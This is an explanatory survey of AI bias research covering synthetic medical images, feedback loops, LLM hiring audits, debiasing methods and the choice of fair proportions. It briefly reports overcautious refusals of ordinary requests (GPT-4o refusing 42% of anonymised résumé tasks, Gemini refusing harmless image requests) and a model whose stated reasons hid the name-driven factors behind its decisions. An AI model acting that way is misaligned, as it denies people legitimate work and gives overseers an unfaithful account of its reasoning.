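The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, lets more organisations process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 10 had allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, though it does not require this second group to check for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and developers must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected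 the bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January.

The duties themselves will apply later than planned. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the category that includes hiring software has until 2 December 2027 to comply, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Legislators wanted the permission to apply sooner so that developers could start correcting their data. Before using anyone's real race or health records, however, a developer must establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough.

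## Filling gaps with generated data, and the risk of training on model output

A developer who cannot collect enough records from a small group can use a generative model to produce more. Adding this synthetic data is another form of rebalancing, so it also bears on the fourth claim. But the generator has usually learned from the same scarce records. If it was trained on very few X-rays of Asian women, it is unclear what a classifier could learn from a thousand synthetic ones.

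### Old features in new combinations

Suppose the minority patients in the drug example need 20 milligrams on average, but the 100 in the hospital's records happen to average 20.6. A generator fitted to those records will produce 800 more records that also average about 20.6. The hospital then has 900 minority records, but its estimate is no better than before. Data from another 800 real patients would have made the estimate much more accurate.

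Generated records help only if the generator contributes something that the classifier would not have learned from the real records alone. For example, a collection might have many X-rays of men with pneumonia, many of healthy women, and hardly any of women with pneumonia. A generator can combine the signs of pneumonia learned from the men with the anatomy learned from the healthy women. If pneumonia looks the same in both sexes, the new images are useful because they stop the classifier from treating being female as a sign of health. If ill women show a sign that men do not, the generator has hardly any examples to learn it from, and its images will train the classifier to expect the same signs in women as in men.

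Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, split the problem into three factors:

p(x, a, y) = p(x | a, y) × p(a | y) × p(y),

where x is the image, a the patient's group and y the diagnosis. A developer controls the last two factors by choosing how many images of each kind to request. The first factor, what a disease looks like in a given group, has to come from the generator. Their theory assumes that the real data get this factor right and only the shares wrong, which is least safe for a group with a handful of images.

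Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* that recombination works well on everyday photographs. One of their datasets shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, and some combinations are rare. For each training photograph, they adjusted an image generator until it could reproduce the object, then used it to generate images of that object in other settings. Adding 229,000 of these images raised worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2% without lowering overall accuracy. The best method that used only real photographs reached 43.3%. Adding images that an ordinary generator made from descriptions of the same combinations gave 33.5%, no better than adding none. The researchers argue that the ordinary generator's images differ too much from the original dataset in viewpoint and background.

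Another method, which steers the generator using a classifier's uncertainty, also reached 49.2%, so this gain does not require personalisation. These results may not extend to patients, because a disease may look different on light and dark skin, while a ball looks much the same on sand and on a road.

### Three kinds of medical image

Ktena and colleagues trained a diffusion model on real medical images labeled by diagnosis. In two of three tests, they also labeled each image with the hospital or the patient's group, then had the model generate equal numbers of images for each hospital or group while keeping each disease as common as in the real data. They then trained a classifier on a mix of real and generated images, choosing the proportions that worked best on a validation set.

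| | Lymph-node tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given to the generator | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and sex, age or skin tone |
| Extra unlabelled images | 1.8 million | None | Yes, including the outside populations |
| Generated share of the classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Relative gain on outside images | 48.5% in accuracy | 5.2% in AUC | 63.5% in high-risk cases caught |

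Most of the improvement in the tissue result, which looks the most impressive for a new hospital, came from randomly altering the colours of real training images to account for differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Adding generated images, with their colours also altered, improved on that by only 3.2%. The generator also had plenty of images from the hospitals with few labelled examples, which lacked only diagnoses. The test therefore shows that a generator can help when labels are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that a generator can compensate for having few patients.

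When Ktena and colleagues added generated chest X-rays to a classifier's training data, the gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6% at an institution that had supplied no training images. Balancing the groups cannot explain the improvement, because the generator had no information about sex and the researchers could not have used it to produce more images of women. They suggest that generated images make a classifier rely less on misleading correlations, which would help whichever group those correlations had harmed.

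The skin test comes closest to the original problem because the researchers cut the number of training images from one sex to at most 100 and trained a new generator on what was left. On photographs from Australia, the classifier detected 63.5% more high-risk cancers than one trained without generated images, and the gap between the sexes shrank considerably. Oversampling the real images narrowed the gap only slightly. But the generator had been trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so this population was new only to the classifier.

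Dermatologists also reviewed 488 of the generated skin images and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of real images. The generated images tended to be textbook examples. In more than 15,000 real training images, the researchers found only five that experts had confidently agreed were melanoma, while the generator could produce such images on demand. Clear examples may help a classifier learn to recognize a disease, but they do not include the unusual forms that doctors miss.

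### X-rays made to order

Later generators let a developer specify the patient's demographics as well as the disease. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adapted a general image generator to X-rays from the Boston hospital. Their model, RoentGen-v2, takes a radiologist's summary and the patient's age, sex and race. They requested equal numbers of images for four racial categories, and discarded any request whose images kept failing an automatic check of apparent age, sex and race.

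| Category | Real training images | Accepted synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 |
| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 |

These counts imply that about 37% of the requests for Asian patients failed, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the other categories. The generator did worst for the group with the fewest real images, as the puzzle implies. The check may also have contributed to the failures, since a program that judges race from an X-ray can make mistakes.

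The classifier still improved for most patients. Training it on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards worked best, raising AUC by an average of 6.5% across five collections, compared with 2.7% for mixing the two. Training in sequence also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis rates between groups by an average of 19.3%. In Boston, that gap fell from 26 to 21 percentage points for groups defined by sex and race. The gap in AUC between the same groups did not change, and Asian women were the only one of the eight groups without a significant gain. Small numbers of test patients might explain that exception, but it is also the one a developer would expect if training data were scarce.

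Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, trained a larger generator, ChexGen, on about 960,000 X-rays from eight public collections. They added its images to the smaller groups in the Boston data until each group was as large as the largest. The F1 score, which falls with both missed illness and false alarms, rose from 0.321 to 0.394 for the racial group with the worst results. The gap between the best and worst racial groups fell from 2.9 to 1.2 points. ChexGen's training data also included patients from seven other collections, so its images could carry information that the Boston data lacked. Ji and colleagues add that the model's usefulness for rare conditions needs further testing.

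### Synthetic images first, real images last

The order of training mattered even more in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), a study of recognising COVID-19 in single slices of lung CT scans. The researchers generated 40,000 slices, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age band (five in total) and diagnosis. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

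| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

When synthetic slices outnumber real ones by 80 to 1 in a single mixture, the generator's errors dominate the training. Training on the real slices last can correct those errors. Scores were about 0.12 lower when the synthetic slices copied the real data's mix of ages and sexes than when they were balanced across those groups, regardless of how much real data followed. This comparison is good evidence for generating more of the rare groups, though it comes from one generator and one dataset.

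Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as a hundredfold reduction in real data. That reduction applies only to a hospital that receives an already trained generator, because theirs was trained on 62,829 real slices, none of which were used to train the real-only classifier. The generated slices also followed the requested balance only loosely. When a separate program guessed their age band, it matched the requested band only about a third of the time, where chance would give a fifth.

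They also tried synthetic scans as test data, since a hospital may have too few real patients from a group to measure the error rate for that group. The synthetic test ranked the groups in the same order as a large real test, while a small real test often got the order wrong. But most of the patients available for the large real test had also supplied the generator's training images, and this overlap accounts for some of the agreement.

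### How rare cases disappear

All these classifiers learned from a generator that had learned from real patients. If a later generator learns from the output of an earlier one, rare cases can vanish. Suppose a type of patient makes up 2% of the population, and a model produces 100 records in exactly the right proportions. The chance that none of them is of this type is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

A new model that learns only from those records gives the missing type a probability of zero, so the type cannot return. There is also a 27% chance that the sample contains exactly one record of that type. Its share is then 1%, and the chance of losing it in the next generation rises to 37%.

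The models in this example have no bias toward common cases, but in any one chain of models, chance still eventually eliminates either the rare type or everyone else. The rare type disappears in 98% of chains, although its average share across many chains stays at 2%. Larger samples slow this process greatly, since a sample of 10,000 would almost never miss the rare type. A model that favours likely outputs speeds it up. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, for example, would cut a 2% share to 0.04% in a single generation.

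Experiments show the same order of loss. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), an essay on language models and linguistic diversity, cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which improbable events disappeared first. In Vanmassenhove's earlier research on machine translation, systems favoured the French masculine "président" over "présidente", and the feminine plural "présidentes" vanished altogether.

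The medical version could be more dangerous. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and images, from a cycle with no required verification. Rare but critical findings such as collapsed lungs disappeared, and the patients represented became mostly middle-aged men. After two generations, doctors who did not know where the documents came from found them clinically useless. The study tested unchecked reuse, so its conditions differ from those in a hospital whose staff correct the notes, and it does not measure what is happening in hospitals now.

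### When feedback stays stable

A model can also distort later data by labelling real photographs. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, of whom two-thirds are nurses. A classifier that always gives the most probable answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If the dataset doubles in size by adding photographs labelled this way, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time leaves the share unchanged.

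In their general model, people label m new examples in each round and the current model labels k. Developers then retrain the model on everything so far. Suppose that a newly trained model exaggerates the skew in its training data by at most δ, and that its skew settles at b above the one in the human labels. The model's share of the new labels, k/(m + k), carries that excess into the next round, so

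b ≤ δ + b × k/(m + k), which gives b ≤ δ × (m + k)/m.

If the model supplies half of the new labels, the skew can grow to at most 2δ. If it supplies 80%, the limit is 5δ. Without new human labels, there is no limit. Stability therefore depends on both a steady supply of human labels and a model that reproduces proportions accurately.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on a large set of computer-generated pictures, half of them of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The results for gender were much worse. For that test, Taori and Hashimoto used the photographs of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification, and selected the activities that mostly showed women. Women made up 70% of the people in the data but about 90% in the first model's predictions. With δ already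 at 20 points, the formula offers no useful protection. After 16 rounds the share of women reached 97%, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Most of the skew was present after the first round of training, and feedback added the rest. In activities that mostly showed men, the share of men rose in the same way.

### Group bias over ten generations

Training generators on model output does not always increase group bias. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, repeatedly trained an image generator, added its pictures to the original data and trained the next generator on the mixture. They ran up to ten generations, kept all the real pictures, discarded older synthetic ones and filtered out low-quality pictures.

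On coloured digits, the gaps between colours did not grow steadily, even when the original data paired colours and digits unevenly. On photographs of animals and objects, most classifiers trained from scratch ended with smaller gaps between groups, but several pretrained on another collection ended with larger ones. On a third collection, chosen because its backgrounds indicate the correct label, classifiers came to rely less on the background.

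These results rule out a general law that each generation is more biased than the last, but they offer only limited reassurance. One small network lost up to 20% of its accuracy on the photographs while some of its gaps narrowed, which may be a case of levelling down. The groups were colours and kinds of object, not people. The experiment also included safeguards that the medical study of unverified output left out, which could explain their very different conclusions.

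### Conditions that separate help from harm

Keeping the real data has the clearest justification. In the 2% example, if the original records include the rare type and every later model trains on them, the type cannot disappear. If the originals are lost but half of each new sample of 100 comes from real patients, a vanished type has a 64% chance of returning in each round. In the gender experiment, the skew reached 95% even though people supplied half of the new labels, so real data alone may not be enough.

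Deliberately sampling rare groups can restore their share of the data, and the lung scans show that it can improve results for the worst-performing group, but it does not restore variety. If the generator learned a type of image from only two patients, a developer who requests 50 images of that type may get 50 that resemble those patients. The developer also has to name the group in the request, so a gap that the developer has not noticed will remain.

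The stronger reason for expert checks is that automatic checks miss some kinds of error. The program that filtered the RoentGen-v2 images tested whether a patient looked the right age, sex and race, but not whether the disease looked right. Radiologists can judge that, although the two who rated ChexGen's images differed widely, with average scores of 1.41 and 0.49 on a scale from −2 to 2. The images may not need to be perfect, however. The skin classifier improved even though dermatologists could not diagnose half of the generated images they saw, and nobody used their ratings to filter the training set. A test on real patients from the underrepresented group is therefore a better guide to whether generated images help than how the images look.

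Ktena and colleagues also advise labeling synthetic images in databases. Without labels, later developers cannot tell how much of a group's data came from patients, and may count a thousand synthetic images based on a few patients as a thousand different patients.

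## Correcting a model after training, and the dispute over the right proportions

People who use a finished model can rarely change its training data, but they can try to correct its output. They can tell the model to ignore race and sex, hide applicants' names, train the model a little further, or edit the numbers it computes internally. If any of these works, rebalancing the data (the fourth claim) is not the only remedy for a skew, though success would not show that scarce data had caused the skew. Every method needs target proportions, and people disagree about what those should be.

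### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt changes the probabilities of a model's answers without changing the model, so anyone can use one. Early studies found that a few sentences telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the gaps between names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether this holds when the prompt resembles a real employer's.

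They gave models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder of the law, and another prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under about 2 percentage points in all four models with public weights. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points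 averaged over the four instructions, and about 15 for a single instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

Nobody has fully explained why the instructions stopped working. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it, and they also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. Acceptance rates may be part of the reason. In the simple test, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change them. With the company details, they accepted 40% to 83%. Some of the apparent fairness in simple tests may therefore be a result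 of high acceptance rates.

Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted Tamika Williams because her skills from government work would transfer to a technology company, but rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

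Other tests of instructions have been no more encouraging. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a statement about diversity and fairness, a request for reasons, and both together. None consistently reduced the differences between men and women. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In the PNAS study, too, asking for neutrality barely changed the scores.

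### A Japanese test of two remedies

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared an instruction with name removal. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each one in turn with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and health care. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference was clear in four of the models, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was small enough to be due to chance.

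The instruction, written in Japanese, told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender and not to infer one from the other. It narrowed the gap by about 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so a better one might narrow the gap more.

For the second remedy, a program replaced every name with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap in the four models that the researchers could analyse. The design guaranteed this result, because the man's and woman's versions of the résumé were identical once the names were gone. The test therefore shows that the program caught every name, but not that a real man and a real woman, whose résumés differ in other ways, would be treated equally.

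The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict with the model's safety filter. An employer would have to check for such refusals before relying on the method.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

Removing names leaves every other clue in place. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the applicant's name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap between men and women in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The rest came from descriptive wording, which no name filter would touch. (The researchers chose stereotyped wording on purpose, so its share may be smaller in ordinary résumés.)

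In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,100 anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore, which differed in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured the details associated with Chinese and white men. This result differs from the findings of most name-swap audits of recent models.

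An employer could delete the languages too. To see what clues would remain, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language, and they differed only in a short passage about community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

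Yet being able to identify a candidate's background hardly affected the scores the models gave. Any common difference between minority and Anglo-Australian candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. All the candidates met every essential requirement and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so there was little room for a gap in who advanced, as in the simple tests of instructions. The result still shows that a model can recognise a group without treating it differently, as with the X-ray models that could detect race. A failed attempt to hide an applicant's background is a reason to test the model's decisions, but it is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

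Chen and Xiao also show how such a test can mislead. When they made the models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, one group's selection rate appeared to be only 39% of another's. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal.

### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the correction does not depend on an instruction in the prompt. But training on general examples of good behaviour can change hiring decisions in unintended ways.

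*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) measured this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The test used invented candidates with stated demographics and qualifications across 177 occupations. The study's figures imply the following changes.

| Candidates compared | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
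| Women, relative to men | 3% more likely to be chosen | 13% more likely |
| Black, relative to white | 2% more likely | 10% more likely |
| Disabled, relative to non-disabled | 3% less likely | 8% less likely |

This comes close to the missing test of whether post-training explains the reversal across model generations. It supports part of that explanation, since post-training greatly enlarged the advantages of women and Black candidates. But the models already slightly favoured these candidates beforehand, so post-training strengthened an existing preference rather than overcorrecting a bias towards men or white candidates. The untuned models also barely responded to qualifications, and post-training raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Some of the growth in the demographic gaps may therefore come from the models starting to distinguish between candidates at all.

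Scarce training examples may explain why disabled candidates did not receive the benefit that the other groups did. The researchers could count examples for Olmo 3, one of the model families, because its training data is public. Among examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This pattern fits the explanation, but three groups in one family of models are too few to establish it. A better test would add examples about disability and train the model again.

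Fine-tuning can also hide a pattern without removing it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found models that treated matched mortgage applicants equally but still carried information about race internally. Further tuning could make that information affect decisions again. A correction's effect can also depend on the settings used to run the model. The share of women in the retrained image generator's output, for example, shifted with the guidance setting.

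### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from inside the models. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every word in a text. The researchers gave the models simple invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the lists for each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction along which the model separates the groups. They did the same for men and women.

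The edit moves every list to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where v is the original list, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the list's position along it and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about one group average 8 along the direction and texts about the other average 4, so the midpoint is 6. A list at 7.5 moves to 6, and so does a list at 4.2. The rest of the list's content stays the same. The program repeats this at every layer and every word.

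In the realistic tests, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked on clues other than names. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap. Because it was built only from differences in race and gender, the result suggests that race was behind much of the gap, though the colleges may differ in other ways.

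The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

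Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't explain the full change for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups have a 12-point gap and the lower group rises to meet the higher one, the average rises by only 6 points. This model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made it more lenient towards everyone. An employer would then have to reset the standard for an interview.

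When the researchers tried a cruder edit, setting the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports a related failure in language models that recommend books and films, where removing the gender direction made the recommendations for men and women differ more.

Internal editing is the most effective of these methods in the hiring tests, but few employers can use it because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the makers of commercial models do not provide. It also corrects only the biases that someone thought to look for, so an edit for race and gender would probably leave a penalty for disability in place.

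### Overcorrection

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the word "overdebiasing" for models that score men below women with the same résumé. They gave ten models 300 real résumés from health care, finance and construction, each in three versions that presented the applicant as a man, as a woman or with no stated gender. All ten models ranked the women's versions higher on average. For seven, the gap was statistically significant in at least one industry, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o it was significant in all three.

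When a model ranked the three versions of a résumé unequally, it most often placed the man's version below the other two or the woman's version above them. Compared with the version with no gender, the models were therefore penalising men in some cases and rewarding women in others.

The researchers also shortened the résumés, in some cases to about a tenth of their length. If a model were using gender to guess at missing qualifications, the gap should depend on how much the résumé left out. In eight of the ten models, the gap did not change significantly. Guessing at qualifications is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the study does not show that developers' corrections caused it, as "overdebiasing" implies, because it tested only finished models. Five of the models were also harder on men in health care, where most workers are women, than in the other industries, which a general overcorrection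 would not by itself explain.

The best-known image overcorrection has a clearer cause, because the developer admitted it. In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. Users soon found that it produced racially diverse groups when they asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports. Google suspended the generation of people about three weeks after launch. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results had "shown bias" and were unacceptable, according to Michigan Public (2024).

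Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, says the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for someone walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning did not account for prompts that should not produce a range, and the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google announced the return of images of people in late August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* describes a gradual release that began with paying customers after further technical work and testing.

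Google had applied one idea of the right proportions to every prompt. A mix of people that is sensible for dog walkers can be inaccurate for the Founding Fathers, so a developer must decide what the output should match before choosing a correction.

### Matching the training data

One answer is that a generator should reproduce the proportions in its training data. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, give this idea a precise form. Their generator sees a stream of valid examples, such as pictures of animals, and after each one it produces a probability for every possible output. It is α-representative if, for every group A on a chosen list,

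|P(output belongs to A) − A's share of the distinct examples so far| ≤ α.

If 30% of the distinct examples show women and α is 0.05, between 25% and 35% of the output must show women. The generator has to satisfy this after every example and, from some point on, produce only outputs that are valid and new.

Either condition may be easy to meet on its own. A generator that repeated its training examples would match their proportions perfectly but create nothing new. The two conditions can conflict when every possible member of a group has already appeared, because the generator cannot produce a new one. If that group makes up a tenth of the examples so far and α is below 0.1, the generator must break one of the conditions.

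Peale and colleagues prove that a generator can eventually satisfy both whenever there are finitely many candidate rules for what counts as valid and finitely many groups that do not overlap. They also prove that no single procedure can do this in all such cases if it is limited at each step to finitely many yes-or-no queries about whether an item is valid or belongs to a group. Generation with no condition on groups is possible under the same restriction. These results concern what is possible in principle and do not measure how far any real model falls short.

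The best argument for this target is that it rules out large bias amplification without anyone having to decide what society should look like. It protects the smallest groups least. If α is 0.01, a group that supplies 0.5% of the examples can disappear from the output. Data that are already skewed are the hardest case. For example, a generator that matched the Fitzpatrick17k collection would show light skin in 86% of its pictures. Peale and colleagues suggest supplying "gold-standard" data that reflect the developer's values, but someone would still have to choose the proportions in those data, which is the matter in dispute.

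### Matching the world, or showing everyone equally

Matching a model's output to the real workforce or patient population avoids distortions from what people happened to photograph or write down. The argument for this approach is accuracy, which matters when medical students learn from invented patients. Accuracy can also matter to people who want change, because pictures that show women as half of all chief executives hide the fact that women hold a third of the posts.

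Matching real-world proportions is hardest to defend when those proportions result from exclusion. If employers have kept women out of a trade, a generator that matches the workforce will show mostly men, which is discouraging for girls who ask for pictures of that trade. Accurate proportions can also make teaching material less useful. If 2% of the patients with a skin cancer have dark skin, a proportional set of 50 teaching cases would include only one such patient, which is hardly enough to learn from.

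The usual alternative is equal shares. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding features that image generators rarely show, defines bias as any difference in probability among a set of attributes for the same prompt. Equal shares are appealing because the prompt "an engineer" doesn't specify a sex, so an even split adds no assumption of its own. The developer also doesn't need statistics, which may be missing or out of date.

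The Founding Fathers are the hardest case, because an even split would be historically false. The definition would also count a model as biased for showing the correct share of Black sarcoidosis patients. Equal shares also depend on how the developer draws the categories. With four racial groups, each should get 25% of the pictures. If the developer divides one group in two, each group's share falls to 20%, though nothing about the people has changed. Equal shares are also difficult to reach. When Sreelatha and colleagues suppressed the most common attribute in a generator's output, the less common ones did not gain evenly.

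### Treating individuals identically

The fourth target requires a model to give the same answer about two people who differ only in their group, and it sets no proportions. Gao and colleagues count a preference for Black applicants as a failure of equal treatment, just like a preference for white applicants. The argument for this target is strongest when there is a real applicant, who did not choose the group's average and should not lose a job because of it. A name-swap audit can also directly test whether a model meets it.

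Treating applicants identically can conflict with any target for proportions. Suppose 80 men and 20 women, all equally qualified, apply for ten jobs. Identical treatment gives each applicant a 10% chance, so on average eight men and two women get jobs. To hire five of each, the employer would have to give each woman a 25% chance and each man a 6.25% chance. Someone who cares about the make-up of the profession may accept that difference, but the men have a reasonable complaint.

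Identical treatment is hardest to defend in the case of disability. If a blind applicant and a sighted one take the same printed test, the employer treats them identically but learns nothing about the blind applicant's ability. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that US disability law therefore emphasises reasonable accommodation and not merely the same treatment. A model that ignored every mention of disability might pass a name-swap audit and still deny disabled applicants the adjustments that would let them compete.

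### Depicting a nurse and choosing between two nurses

Much of the dispute comes from applying one standard to different tasks. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and someone asks a model for 100 pictures of a nurse. No real nurse gains or loses a job because of the pictures, and the rule "treat individuals identically" doesn't help because there are no individuals to compare. The choice has to be about proportions. Ninety pictures of women would suit an article about the profession as it is, and fifty might suit a campaign to recruit men.

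Suppose a hospital asks the model to choose between Maria and David, two nurses with the same record. The share of women in nursing is not evidence of which one is better. If the model chose the woman in nine out of ten such pairs, its choices would match the workforce exactly, but the impact ratio for men would be 0.11. The model should treat men and women identically in this case, and the proportions in the profession don't justify doing otherwise.

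The internal edit by Karvonen and Marks reflects this distinction. They wanted to stop race and gender from affecting interview decisions, and did not try to erase everything a model has learned about who tends to work as a nurse.

The distinction is not the same as the one between generative models and classifiers. A chatbot that writes a real woman's résumé is generating text, but the text is about her. If it understates her experience, she could miss out on a job, even if women in her occupation do have less experience on average.
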